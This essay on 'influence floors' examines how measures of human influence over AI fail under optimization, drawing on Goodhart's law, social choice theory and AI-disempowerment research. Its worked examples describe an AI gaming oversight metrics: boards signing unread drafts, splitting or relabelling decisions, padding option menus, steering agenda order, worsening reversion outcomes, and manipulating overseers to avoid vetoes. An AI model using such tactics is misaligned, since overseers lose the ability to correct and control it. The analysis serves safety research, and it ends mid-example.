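# When an AI must preserve human influence: how measures of influence fail under optimization

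## What an influence floor is and why it might fail

An influence floor is a rule that lets an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue its objective only while a stated measure of human influence stays at or above a set level. For example, an AI that runs a company's purchasing, drafts a ministry's regulations or manages a power grid would have to drop any plan that left people with less say over what happens than the floor requires.

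An influence floor is attractive because nobody has to write down everything that humans value before switching the system on. If people keep enough influence, they can correct a badly chosen objective later, so those who disagree about what an AI should do might still agree on this minimum. But an AI can only obey a rule about a stated measure, something that somebody computes or counts, and signatures are much easier to count than influence. A capable system may find ways to keep the number of signatures high while the decisions that matter happen elsewhere.

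### The rule as a formula

In the notation of constrained optimization, the mathematics of doing as well as possible within limits, the rule looks like this:

> choose π from Π to maximize U(π), subject to M(π) ≥ t

Here π is a policy, a complete plan for what the AI does in every situation it may meet, and Π is the set of all policies available to it. U(π) is the policy's score on the AI's objective, such as profit. M(π) is the influence measure, a number representing human influence under that policy, and t is the threshold. The AI discards every policy whose M falls below t, then chooses the remaining policy with the highest U.

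The designers care about effective influence, T(π), which is how much the outcomes that matter would differ if informed humans decided differently. T can't be measured directly because it depends on decisions that people did not make, so the floor constrains a proxy, M, instead. The designers hope that whenever M(π) ≥ t, T(π) is high enough too. The floor fails if the AI settles on a policy that satisfies M(π) ≥ t but leaves T(π) low.

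T must also specify whose influence it covers, and over what. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A factory manager may lose control of the daily schedule while the owners still decide whether the factory stays open. They add that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts the processes people rely on. So designers cannot calculate T by subtracting the AI's power from a total.

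### A board that signs everything

Suppose a company's AI drafts every contract, the board signs every one, and no contract takes effect without the board's signature. The board then has at least nominal influence, which is influence that exists in form, such as a signature or a right of refusal, whether or not it changes outcomes. The signatures alone don't show whether the board also has effective influence.

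If the directors read the drafts, understand the terms, and can send a draft back and get a different contract, T is high. Now suppose instead that four hundred drafts arrive each month, an hour before the deadline, with a one-page summary that the same AI wrote. The directors sign. They might want half of the drafts changed if they knew what was in them, but they have no way to find out in time. A measure that counts signatures would still give both boards the same score.

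T depends on what would have happened if the directors, properly informed, had wanted something else, so the frequency of refusals does not determine it either. A board that never sends anything back may have a great deal of effective influence if the AI writes each contract to suit directors who would otherwise reject it. It is also possible for a board to refuse often and have very little influence, if the same terms come back reworded each time.

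### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Designers would presumably choose an M that tracks T at the time they choose it. The classic reason to expect M to stop tracking T later comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and they began to target the quantity of money as a manageable stand-in. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of this, but that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures the authorities had picked as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure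 is placed upon it for control purposes".

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

Goodhart describes his own version of the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation, so it is a rule of thumb. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) has since separated several distinct mechanisms that go under the name. Goodhart also remarks that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation by the people they regulate. A company that operates an AI under an influence floor would have the same incentive, since a breach would stop the AI's work.

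The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion in the same decade. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. According to Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's examples include police forces under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solve. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed, which improved the statistics but made justice worse. A board could decline in the same way. If only signatures count, meetings fill up with signing, and the directors lose the time, and eventually the skill, to review contracts.

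### Why a floor differs from a target

If the designers added M directly to the objective, every increase in M would earn the AI more reward, so it would push M as high as it could, well beyond anything they had in mind when they chose the measure. A floor removes that incentive, because raising M above t earns the AI nothing. The AI instead has an incentive to reach t while giving up as little U as possible.

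Some invented figures for the contract-writing AI illustrate this. The floor requires signatures on at least 95% of contracts, and the AI can choose among three policies.

| Policy | Score on objective (U) | Contracts with signatures (M) | Effective influence (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI concludes contracts without the board | 100 | 0% | None |
| Directors review every draft | 90 | 100% | High |
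| Directors sign 95% of drafts unread | 99 | 95% | Very low |

With no floor, the AI bypasses the board and scores 100. The floor rules that policy out. Of the two remaining policies, having the board sign contracts unread scores nine points more than real review. Real review has a higher M, but the AI gains nothing from M above the threshold. Someone who watches only profit and the signature count will see a compliant system that is performing well. The unsigned 5% would not be a random sample either, because the AI gains most by leaving out the contracts the board was most likely to refuse.

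The AI gains the nine points by satisfying the measure without preserving human influence. Whether it does so depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard a system searches for ways to score well on its objective within its constraints. A weak system might preserve human influence because it never finds the higher-scoring policy. A stronger one searches more of Π, so the same floor could work for years and then fail after an upgrade, with no change to the rule.

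If careful review instead did not lower the AI's score, perhaps because the directors catch mistakes that would have lost the company money, the review policy would score 100 or more and the AI could choose it without any rule. The floor then does not bind, meaning that removing it would not improve the AI's score, so it gives the AI no reason to exploit flaws in the measure. But a floor can also fail to bind because the measure is so loose that every policy passes, including those that shut people out, in which case it protects nobody. An observer who sees only that M is well above t cannot tell which of the two cases applies.

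Designers can therefore help an influence floor work by making real human influence easier for the AI to provide, or by making it harder to fake, ideally harder to fake than to provide.

English hospitals provide a real example of people meeting a threshold without fully serving its purpose. Accident and emergency departments had to see patients within four hours, so a patient seen after three hours and fifty minutes counted for as much as one seen at once. The Independent Social Research Foundation's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts what the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found. Managers wanted to keep their jobs, and they needed no unusual ingenuity to meet the target. They kept patients waiting in ambulance queues until they were sure of seeing them in time, and they put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds. During the measurement period, they also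 drafted in extra staff and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere. The extra staff presumably did patients some good while they were there, but the ambulance queues improved only the figure.

### Where the worry comes from

An AI subject to a floor could search for easy ways to comply far more powerfully than hospital managers can. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gave an influential account of where such a search could lead in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works for goals that can be measured over a short time, because one can try many strategies and keep whatever raises the number. Pursuing a goal that is hard to measure requires understanding why an action will turn out well. Machine learning can try enormous numbers of strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between progress on the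 two kinds of goal. One of his examples, which contrasts increasing one's wealth on paper with increasing one's effective control over resources, is very close to M and T.

His essay describes two cases in which people keep every formal sign of influence. In one, investors go on owning shares in ever more profitable corporations, and some try to use the profits to affect the world, but eventually their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have had an impact. In the other, military leaders who still hold "nominal authority" issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

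Designers can repair the measure each time somebody catches it failing, and Christiano thinks this will work for a while. Later, he expects, the systems will become too complex for people to repair by reasoning about them, and the repair work itself will depend on trial and error against some measured objective. There may also be no moment when people agree that something has gone wrong. For an influence floor, this is the most worrying step in the argument, because it means we cannot assume that designers will always be able to replace a bad M with a better one.

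The essay presents a scenario, without data, of what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Sam Clarke objected in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) that the story of measured goals leaves unclear how likely such a state is to become permanent and how bad it would be. The premise that human reasoning stands still may also be wrong. The same AI systems might help reviewers understand what they are approving, in which case the gap need not grow as fast as Christiano fears. But this reply depends on the reviewers' AI being trustworthy, and the need for trustworthy AI is part of what the floor was supposed to make less urgent.

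Christiano's investors have advisers who deceive them, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans can lose influence without deception or coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. According to the paper, people influence economies and states explicitly, through actions such as voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, and so have to keep them reasonably content. If machines come to do those things better, institutions will no longer need people, and people's explicit influence will weaken too. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them.

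Their argument also bears on whether a floor would bind. They expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that hand substantial control to AI. If they are right, human influence will usually be a competitive disadvantage, and review will rarely pay for itself. Some of the resulting arrangements would resemble the board that signs everything. For example, politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law is.

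Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure the loss of human influence. They suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether humans can still follow it. They leave open the question of which thresholds mark the point where human influence is critically compromised. A floor needs both a measure, M, and a threshold, t. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed thresholds for human participation. But Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no external reference point for checking a measure. They expect limits on AI influence, such as mandatory human oversight, to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around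 it. The nine points in the contract example create a small incentive of this kind.

*Gradual Disempowerment* relies on economic reasoning and historical parallels. It does not measure any actual decline in human influence, so it supports the claim that floors will come under pressure better than any claim about how soon or how strongly. It also raises a problem that even a perfect M would not solve, because the drift it describes can continue while every AI follows its instructions correctly. A thousand companies might each run an AI under a floor that preserves the board's influence, and each board might still find that it can change the company's contracts but cannot slow the market that sets most of their terms.

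## Counting human participation: sign-offs, options and votes

Even for a single company, the designers of an influence floor have to decide what M counts. The easiest things to count are the decisions a person has signed, the options people could choose from, and the votes they hold. Companies and ministries already keep many of these records. Each count fails in a different way, so a fix for signature counts may not work for vote counts.

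### Sign-off share

Sign-off share is the fraction of decisions that a human has approved. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions a year, and define a decision's worth as the gap between choosing well and choosing badly. Of these decisions, 950 are routine, such as orders for spare parts, and are worth 1 unit each. The other 50, such as where to build a factory, are worth 100 units each.

Humans sign all 1,000 decisions. They check the routine orders and change the ones they dislike. They give the 50 large decisions only a token sign-off, meaning they approve each one without a review that could have led them to refuse it, so the AI's draft goes through whatever it contains.

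| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that humans sign | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100% |
| Decisions that humans really decide, by count | 950 / 1,000 | 95% |
| Decisions that humans really decide, by value | 950 / 5,950 | 16% |

The 5,950 in the last row is 950 × 1 plus 50 × 100. With a floor of 90%, this organisation passes both count-based measures, even though the AI decides 84% of the total stakes.

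An AI trying to comply while giving up as little of its objective as possible would probably split decisions this way. Leaving people in charge of spare parts barely affects its objective, so it would hand over the small decisions first and keep the large ones.

The AI can also raise the human share by splitting decisions into smaller ones. Suppose the floor requires humans to make at least 90% of decisions by count, and auditors can tell real decisions from token ones. The AI takes over 200 of the routine orders, which leaves people deciding 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. It then splits each of the 750 into three decisions: choosing the supplier, confirming the quantity and approving the delivery date. Humans now make 2,250 of 2,500 decisions, exactly 90%, but the split has given them no additional say.

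In general, if humans make h decisions and the AI makes a, splitting each human decision into k parts raises the human share to

> kh / (kh + a)

which approaches 100% as k grows. So as long as people decide something, enough splitting will satisfy any threshold below 100%. Merging the AI's own decisions has the same effect. If the AI bundles the 50 large decisions in the original example into one "annual capital plan", the human share by count rises from 95% to 950 out of 951.

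Measuring by value prevents both tricks, as long as the values of the parts always add up to the value of the whole. The share then stays at 16% however anyone divides the decisions.

Weighting decisions by value doesn't stop relabelling. If the AI logs the 50 large choices as "technical configuration", they drop out of the total, and humans make 100% of the remaining decisions, whether measured by count or by value. The label need not be an obvious lie, because the line between a decision and its implementation is often vague. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how a system can turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score, and opportunity into an eligibility threshold before anyone makes a formal decision. A caseworker may then personally decide every application for housing support, and the log would show full human control, even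 though whoever chose the formula for "need" had already settled most of the cases.

The example also assumed that somebody could tell which decisions humans really made. A signature doesn't show this, because people can approve something without considering it, as they often do with consent banners. Finding out requires testing the reviewers, for example by measuring how often they approve proposals they should refuse.

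### Number of options

Another approach is to count what people could have chosen. A longer menu seems to give them more influence than a shorter one, and economists have worked out which assumptions would justify measuring freedom of choice that way. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) propose three axioms for comparing sets of options. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of this literature, gives them in symbols. In words they are:

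1. Any two sets that contain a single option offer equal freedom.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

Only one transitive ranking satisfies all three conditions, though each sounds harmless. (Transitive means that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.) This ranking orders sets by the number of options in them, which Pattanaik and Xu call a "naive principle".

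The proof swaps one option at a time. With four options a, b, c and d, the sets {a} and {c} tie by axiom 1. Adding b to both gives {a, b} and {b, c}, which tie by axiom 3. In the same way, {b} and {d} tie, and adding c shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and any pair of options offers as much freedom as any other pair. By axiom 2, {a, b} beats {a}. Adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} beats {a, c}, so three options beat two. The same steps work for larger sets.

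Suppose a board has to choose where to build a data centre. One menu contains a site in Norway and a site in Ohio, and another contains three neighbouring plots in the same Ohio business park. If freedom is measured by counting options, the second menu gives the board more freedom. An AI that wants to build in Ohio can meet a requirement of at least ten options per decision by listing ten plots in that park.

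The problem comes mostly from axiom 3. Plot 1 alone ties with Norway alone, because neither leaves the board a choice. The axiom requires them to stay tied when we add plot 2 to both, even though the board that had plot 1 has gained almost nothing and the board that had Norway can now choose between two continents.

Ryan describes several attempts to do better. Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) treated options as points in space and took account of the range they cover, so an option lying between existing ones adds nothing. Ten plots in one business park cover almost no range. If the AI adds one absurd option, such as a site in Antarctica, the range becomes enormous, even though the board can still build only in Ohio.

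In later work from 2000, Pattanaik and Xu sorted options into the largest possible groups of similar ones and counted the groups. The ten plots then count once, though Antarctica would still form its own group. Someone also has to define "similar", and an AI that knows the definition can choose options that differ just enough to be counted separately.

One could instead score a menu by its best item, an approach that Ryan traces to the economist David Kreps. Padding and decoys then don't raise the score. But a menu that contains only the board's favourite site scores as well as a menu of every site in the world, so an AI that predicts people's preferences correctly could leave them no choice and still get the highest score. That might serve the directors well, but it gives them no influence, because the same site would be built even if they changed their minds.

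The version closest to effective influence compares menus under several preferences that people might turn out to have. On a strict reading, menu A offers at least as much as menu B only if, under every one of those preferences, A contains something at least as good as anything in B. Ten Ohio plots would then offer less than the menu that includes Norway, because some boards would prefer Norway. However, many pairs of menus become impossible to rank this way. A designer could still use the idea to set a minimum requirement, that every menu contain a good option for each preference on a list, but someone would have to choose which preferences to include.

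All these measures take people's preferences as given, but an AI that advises people also affects what they want. Ji argues that people can have many options and only appear to have a meaningful choice, when a system has made one future look realistic and let people lose sight of the others. His argument is philosophical and does not measure how often this happens. If he is right, counting people's options would not detect it.

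### Votes and decisive coalitions

If a board or committee makes the decisions, the designers could measure human influence by counting votes. Suppose two humans hold 49 votes each, an AI holds 2, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Humans hold 98% of the votes, but any two of the three members can pass a proposal and no member can pass one alone. The AI therefore has the same voting power as each human.

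Banzhaf power, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, reflects this. A member's Banzhaf power is the fraction of the possible combinations of the others' votes in which this member's vote changes the result. With three members, the other two can vote in four ways. If they both vote yes or both vote no, the third member's vote makes no difference. In the two cases where they split, it decides the result. So each member, including the AI with its 2 votes, has a Banzhaf power of one half.

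Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, build a broader set of measures on a related idea in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive if it lost any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

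They also name three ways human agency could erode. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and so change who makes up the decisive groups. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the humans who decide.

For a committee that decides by simple majority, anyone can calculate the coalitions by hand:

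| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 humans, after two leave | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 humans and 2 AIs | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 humans and 5 AIs | 210 | 6 | 0 |

Disenfranchisement produces the second row and AI enfranchisement the last two. The figures reflect changes that a headcount would not. In the third row, all five humans still have their seats, but only 5 of the 35 minimal coalitions can act without an AI.

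Moon and Boudreaux describe a formal end state for this erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The number of coalitions isn't enough of a warning on its own, because five humans who decide only by unanimity also have just one minimal coalition, all five of them. It also matters a great deal who is in the coalition. The claim that the end state is irreversible rests on practical reasons as well as mathematics. In the 2026 RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux says the AIs would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

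Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Such a requirement is very close to an influence floor. They want the minimum to vary by area, according to what legitimacy and reversibility require in each.

A weak version, requiring every decisive coalition to contain at least one human, would be easy to satisfy. The committee of five humans and five AIs complies, because any majority needs six votes. But if the AIs always vote together, they need only one of the five humans to agree. If each human were equally likely to vote either way, the AIs would get what they wanted 31 times out of 32. Banzhaf power does not reflect this, because it gives equal weight to every combination of votes, including the many in which the AIs disagree.

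Requiring every decisive coalition to include a majority of the humans would close this gap, but it would not address an AI that has no vote.

### Choosing the order of the votes

Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways, because people can't notice that an option is missing if they never learn about it. It produces a staged choice, in which humans choose after someone else has fixed the options, their order or their description in a way that settles what matters. Even when every option is available, the order of the votes can determine the outcome.

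Suppose three directors must choose between plans A, B and C. The first director ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. In votes between two plans, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no plan beats both of the others. An AI that schedules the meeting has to hold a vote between two of the plans first, then a vote between the winner and the remaining plan.

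| First vote | Second vote | Winner if directors vote for the plan they prefer | Winner if directors look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| C against A | Winner against B | B | A |

If the directors vote for the plan they like better in each vote, whichever plan enters last wins. In the first row, directors who look ahead can see that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat C, so the first vote is really between C and B. The first director therefore votes for B, despite preferring A, and B wins. The AI has to pick a different order when directors look ahead, but each plan still has an order that makes it win.

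The coalition figures stay the same throughout. Three humans hold all the votes, any two of them can carry a motion, and each has a Banzhaf power of one half. Banzhaf power, like any coalition metric calculated from the voting rule alone, does not depend on who wrote the motions. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend testing whether an AI shapes which alternatives reach people, as well as how many people remain in decisive coalitions.

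Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains that majority preferences never run in a circle if the options lie along a single line, such as levels of spending, and each voter likes options less the further they are in either direction from that voter's favourite. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option. An agenda setter could keep it off the agenda, but once somebody has proposed it, no sequence of honest votes will lead away from it.

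In most decisions, the options differ in more than one respect, and the protection almost always disappears. The classic result comes from *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976), which treats policies as points in a space of two or more dimensions and assumes that each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal point. A chain of majority votes can then lead from any policy to any other, unless some policy is unbeaten, which almost never happens.

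In a small example of such a chain, three directors are setting two budgets, one for maintenance and one for new equipment. The first director's ideal budgets, in millions, are (12, 12), the second's are (18, 12) and the third's are (15, 18). The current plan is (15, 14), and the AI proposes three changes in turn. The table gives each plan's distance from each director's ideal, so a smaller number is better for that director.

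| Plan | First director | Second director | Third director | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 14), current | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | |
| (15, 11) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 | First and second |
| (20, 14) | 8.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | Second and third |
| (9, 19) | 7.6 | 11.4 | 6.1 | First and third |

Every change passes by two votes to one, yet all three directors end up with a plan they like less than the one they started with. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended his earlier result to much more general preferences and found that agendas can generally lead even to policies that every voter likes less than the starting one.

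*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out several conditions that the agenda setter depends on. The setter must know every voter's preferences and be free to choose the order of the votes, the number of proposals, and how far apart the proposals are. Voters must be willing to support a proposal they prefer only slightly, and must vote honestly at each step instead of looking ahead.

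Feld and his co-authors argue that these conditions usually leave the setter with much less power than McKelvey's result suggests. They measure that power with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. The yolk is small when voters are spread fairly evenly around a common centre. The setter then needs an impractically long agenda, or one that jumps back and forth across the space, to move the outcome away from that centre. The three directors are easy to steer away from the centre because their ideal points form a triangle with nobody in the middle.

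One of the conditions suggests a simple defence, which is to vote on the status quo last, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally does. The directors would then finish by comparing (9, 19) with (15, 14), and all three would reject the new plan. The AI could still choose its favourite among the plans that beat the status quo, so the rule would reduce its influence but not remove it. How much the rule protects people depends on the reversion outcome, which is what happens if they refuse.

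A capable AI would weaken some of the other limits. It could learn a good deal about directors' preferences from their messages and past votes, and it could easily plan long agendas, though the directors would still have to sit through the votes. Voters who look ahead seem to offer better protection. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that, when the agenda is fixed in advance, such voters rule out many of the outcomes that an agenda setter could otherwise reach.

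But an AI that drafts proposals all year does not have to fix its agenda in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a setter who makes each new proposal after seeing how the last vote went, facing voters who foresee everything. It calls a problem manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority prefer. Given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. The standard spatial model is almost always manipulable when policies differ in three or more dimensions. Any problem in which the setter can attach payments to proposals is also manipulable, unless some individual has a veto.

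Their simplest example has four policies, which the setter ranks w, x, y, z from best to worst. Voting starts from policy z and lasts three rounds. Three voters rank the policies z-w-x-y, x-y-z-w and y-z-w-x. The setter proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes. All three voters prefer z to w, and all three foresaw this outcome. But refusing y in the first round would not keep z, because the setter would have two rounds left, enough to move from z to y and then to x. The first vote is therefore a choice between ending at w and ending at x, and two of the three voters prefer w.

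Ali and colleagues' result depends on the process having a last round. They cite work on negotiations without one, in which unlimited chances to reconsider severely constrain the setter. They point out that a setter without a natural deadline therefore benefits from inventing one. An AI that controls both the calendar and the drafts could easily invent a deadline. The theorems concern idealised voters, and the paper does not discuss AI, so they give no estimate of how far a real board would drift. But they do show that an agenda setter can decide the outcome even when everyone attends, votes count equally and voters have perfect foresight.

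### What weights can repair, and who would set them

Weights help when a measure counts unequal things as equal. Weighting decisions by value shows that the human share is only 16%, and removes any gain from splitting decisions. Counting groups of similar options gives each extra Ohio plot a weight of zero. Banzhaf power shows that the AI with 2 votes has more influence than its small vote share suggests.

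Decisions missing from the log can't be weighted, however, and giving a signature more weight doesn't make the signer read more carefully. Changing the directors' voting weights doesn't stop agenda control either. As long as none of the three holds half the votes, any two still form a majority, and the majority preferences among A, B and C still run in a circle. Giving one director half the votes or more breaks the circle only by giving that person a veto or outright control.

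A more promising fix would treat agenda-setting as a separate decision and give it a heavy weight. In the example with plans A, B and C, choosing the order determines the outcome, so that choice should carry nearly all the value and the two votes almost none. The AI would then fail to meet a floor based on value unless humans set the order. To apply this more widely, auditors would need a record of which options the AI considered and left out, and the AI would usually keep that record.

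Somebody also has to estimate how much each decision is worth. In the 1,000-decision example, humans decide 16% by value because each large decision is valued at 100 units. If the estimate were 19 units instead, the 50 large decisions would be worth 950 units, the same as the routine ones, and the human share would be 50%. If the AI supplies the estimates, it can meet a required human share by revising them, and so can the company that runs it.

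That points towards an outside body, or the people whom the decisions affect. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choices made in building AI systems as collective decisions, and argues that social choice theory provides principled criteria for judging the procedures used to make them. Choosing weights for an influence floor would be one such decision. But weights for many kinds of decision form a space with many dimensions, where majority preferences tend to cycle. If an AI drafts the proposed weights and decides when people vote on them, it could steer that choice too.

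Humans could avoid this by setting fixed weights themselves before the system starts work. But fixed weights go out of date. If every contract above £1 million counts for 100 units and every smaller one for 1, an AI could replace a £9 million contract with ten £900,000 contracts, and the total weight would fall from 100 to 10 with the same money at stake. To restore the right weight, an auditor would have to estimate effective influence itself, which counts of signatures, options or votes don't measure.

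## Measuring what humans could do: vetoes, empowerment and attainable goals

Designers could instead try to measure what people could bring about if they chose to. This is closer to effective influence, which also depends on what would have happened if people had decided differently. The simplest measure is whether a human can stop the AI. More ambitious measures estimate how many different futures a person could reach, or how many goals they could achieve. All of these require predicting how the world, including the AI, would respond if people acted differently.

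### What a veto is worth

A veto gives its holder a choice between the proposal and the reversion outcome, which is what happens if the proposal is refused. If the reversion outcome is bad enough, the holder will accept a bad proposal. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled this in 1978 as a take-it-or-leave-it offer from one side to the other.

Suppose a company's AI proposes next year's computing budget. The directors want a 10% increase, and they like a budget less the further it is from that figure in either direction. If they reject the proposal, the budget stays at this year's level. The AI's objective is to get as much computing as it can.

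Refusing leaves the directors 10 points from their ideal, and so does a 20% increase. They have no reason to refuse 20%, so the AI proposes it. (They would prefer 19.9% to refusing.) If the AI first lets a supply contract lapse, so that a refusal would cut the budget by 10%, refusing leaves the directors 20 points from their ideal, and they accept a 30% increase.

| If the directors refuse | They accept | The AI gets | Distance from their ideal |
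|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Only 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 5% | 5% to 15% | 15% | 5 |
| 0% | 0% to 20% | 20% | 10 |
| −10% | −10% to 30% | 30% | 20 |

If the ideal is h and the reversion outcome r is no higher than h, the AI gets a budget of 2h − r. Each point by which it lowers r adds a point to the budget.

The directors have the same right of refusal in every row and never use it. A measure of how far a refusal would move the budget rises from 20 points in the third row to 40 in the fourth, even though the directors' position gets worse. They have a nominal veto, which is a right to refuse that is never used or whose use would not improve the outcome. Detecting a nominal veto requires comparing the result with what the directors would have chosen for themselves.

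In the model, the AI knows the directors' ideal exactly. If the AI instead thinks 8% and 10% are equally likely, and a refusal means 0%, then an offer of 20% passes half the time and yields 10% on average, while an offer of 16% always passes. The AI offers 16%, and directors who want 10% end up 6 points from their ideal instead of 10. A right to amend the proposal would help them far more, because they could write in 10%.

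### Managing the people who hold the veto

A veto also needs somebody willing to use it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) splits the power of a veto into capacity, meaning that the switch exists and somebody can throw it, and propensity, meaning how likely the holders are to throw it. An influence floor that measures only capacity would not detect that the holders had become less likely to use the veto.

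Such a fall can be healthy, since overseers who have watched an AI behave well for years have less reason to stop it. Clark calls the fall trust if the overseers keep an accurate view of the AI and decide for themselves, and capture if the AI has degraded their information, options or ability to coordinate. In both cases, an observer sees overseers who rarely intervene.

The single-author preprint argues that even an AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare may gain from capturing its overseers. The goal rules out destroying the population, because that would destroy the welfare the AI is supposed to promote. But overseers sometimes intervene because of liability, competition or political pressure, and the AI may expect some of those interventions to reduce welfare. If it manipulates the overseers into leaving it alone, it counts only their welfare as lost, and there are very few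 of them.

For example, suppose an AI looks after the welfare of a million people, ten of whom can stop it. Manipulating those ten would halve each one's welfare, a loss equal to the welfare of five people. If total welfare rises by 0.1% when the AI is free from interventions, the gain equals the welfare of a thousand people. An AI that maximizes total welfare will therefore manipulate the ten.

Clark writes the AI's net gain from a campaign of influence, before counting any harm to the overseers, as

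> N = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d) − S

q is the chance that the campaign succeeds, Δ is the expected loss from vetoes that success would remove, and c is what the AI gives up to run the campaign. The campaign provokes a veto with probability p, and d′ − d is the extra loss if it does. S is what the AI loses because manipulated overseers contribute less. All quantities except the probabilities q and p are shares of the most the AI could achieve.

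The harm to the overseers is μρ, where ρ is the share of the population that holds the veto and μ is the share of an overseer's own welfare that the manipulation destroys. The welfare goal deters capture only if N ≤ μρ. Since μ is at most 1, the goal cannot deter a campaign whose N exceeds ρ. Clark puts the staff of all frontier laboratories and their regulators at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion people, which makes ρ about 0.0000025. To deter a campaign that gains a thousandth of the goal, at least about 8 million people would have to hold the veto.

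This argument rests on many assumptions, most of which Clark states. The AI must add up welfare person by person, without giving extra weight to the worst off. Only the overseers can be harmed, but on many theories of welfare everyone who lives under captured oversight is worse off, and then the small number of overseers no longer matters. The campaign must also stay narrow, because manipulating the public would harm many more people. The inequality equates the most the AI could achieve with the population's whole welfare, and Clark says there is no evidence for this. N may also be zero or negative, in which case the AI has no reason to manipulate the overseers. Clark declines to estimate N because every component would be a guess. The paper therefore describes a possible incentive, strongest where a few people oversee an AI with enormous effects, but doesn't show that any system has it.

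### When an AI has reason to defer

The most important assumption is that the AI sees no benefit in being corrected. Clark calls such an AI "settled", meaning that it is sure of its goal and doesn't expect overseers to catch its mistakes. If it did expect this, capture would mean losing the value of those corrections, and that loss would not shrink with the number of overseers.

The off-switch game, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models the opposite case. An AI's objective is to do what the human wants, but it doesn't know whether the plan it is considering would do that. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

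- Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad.

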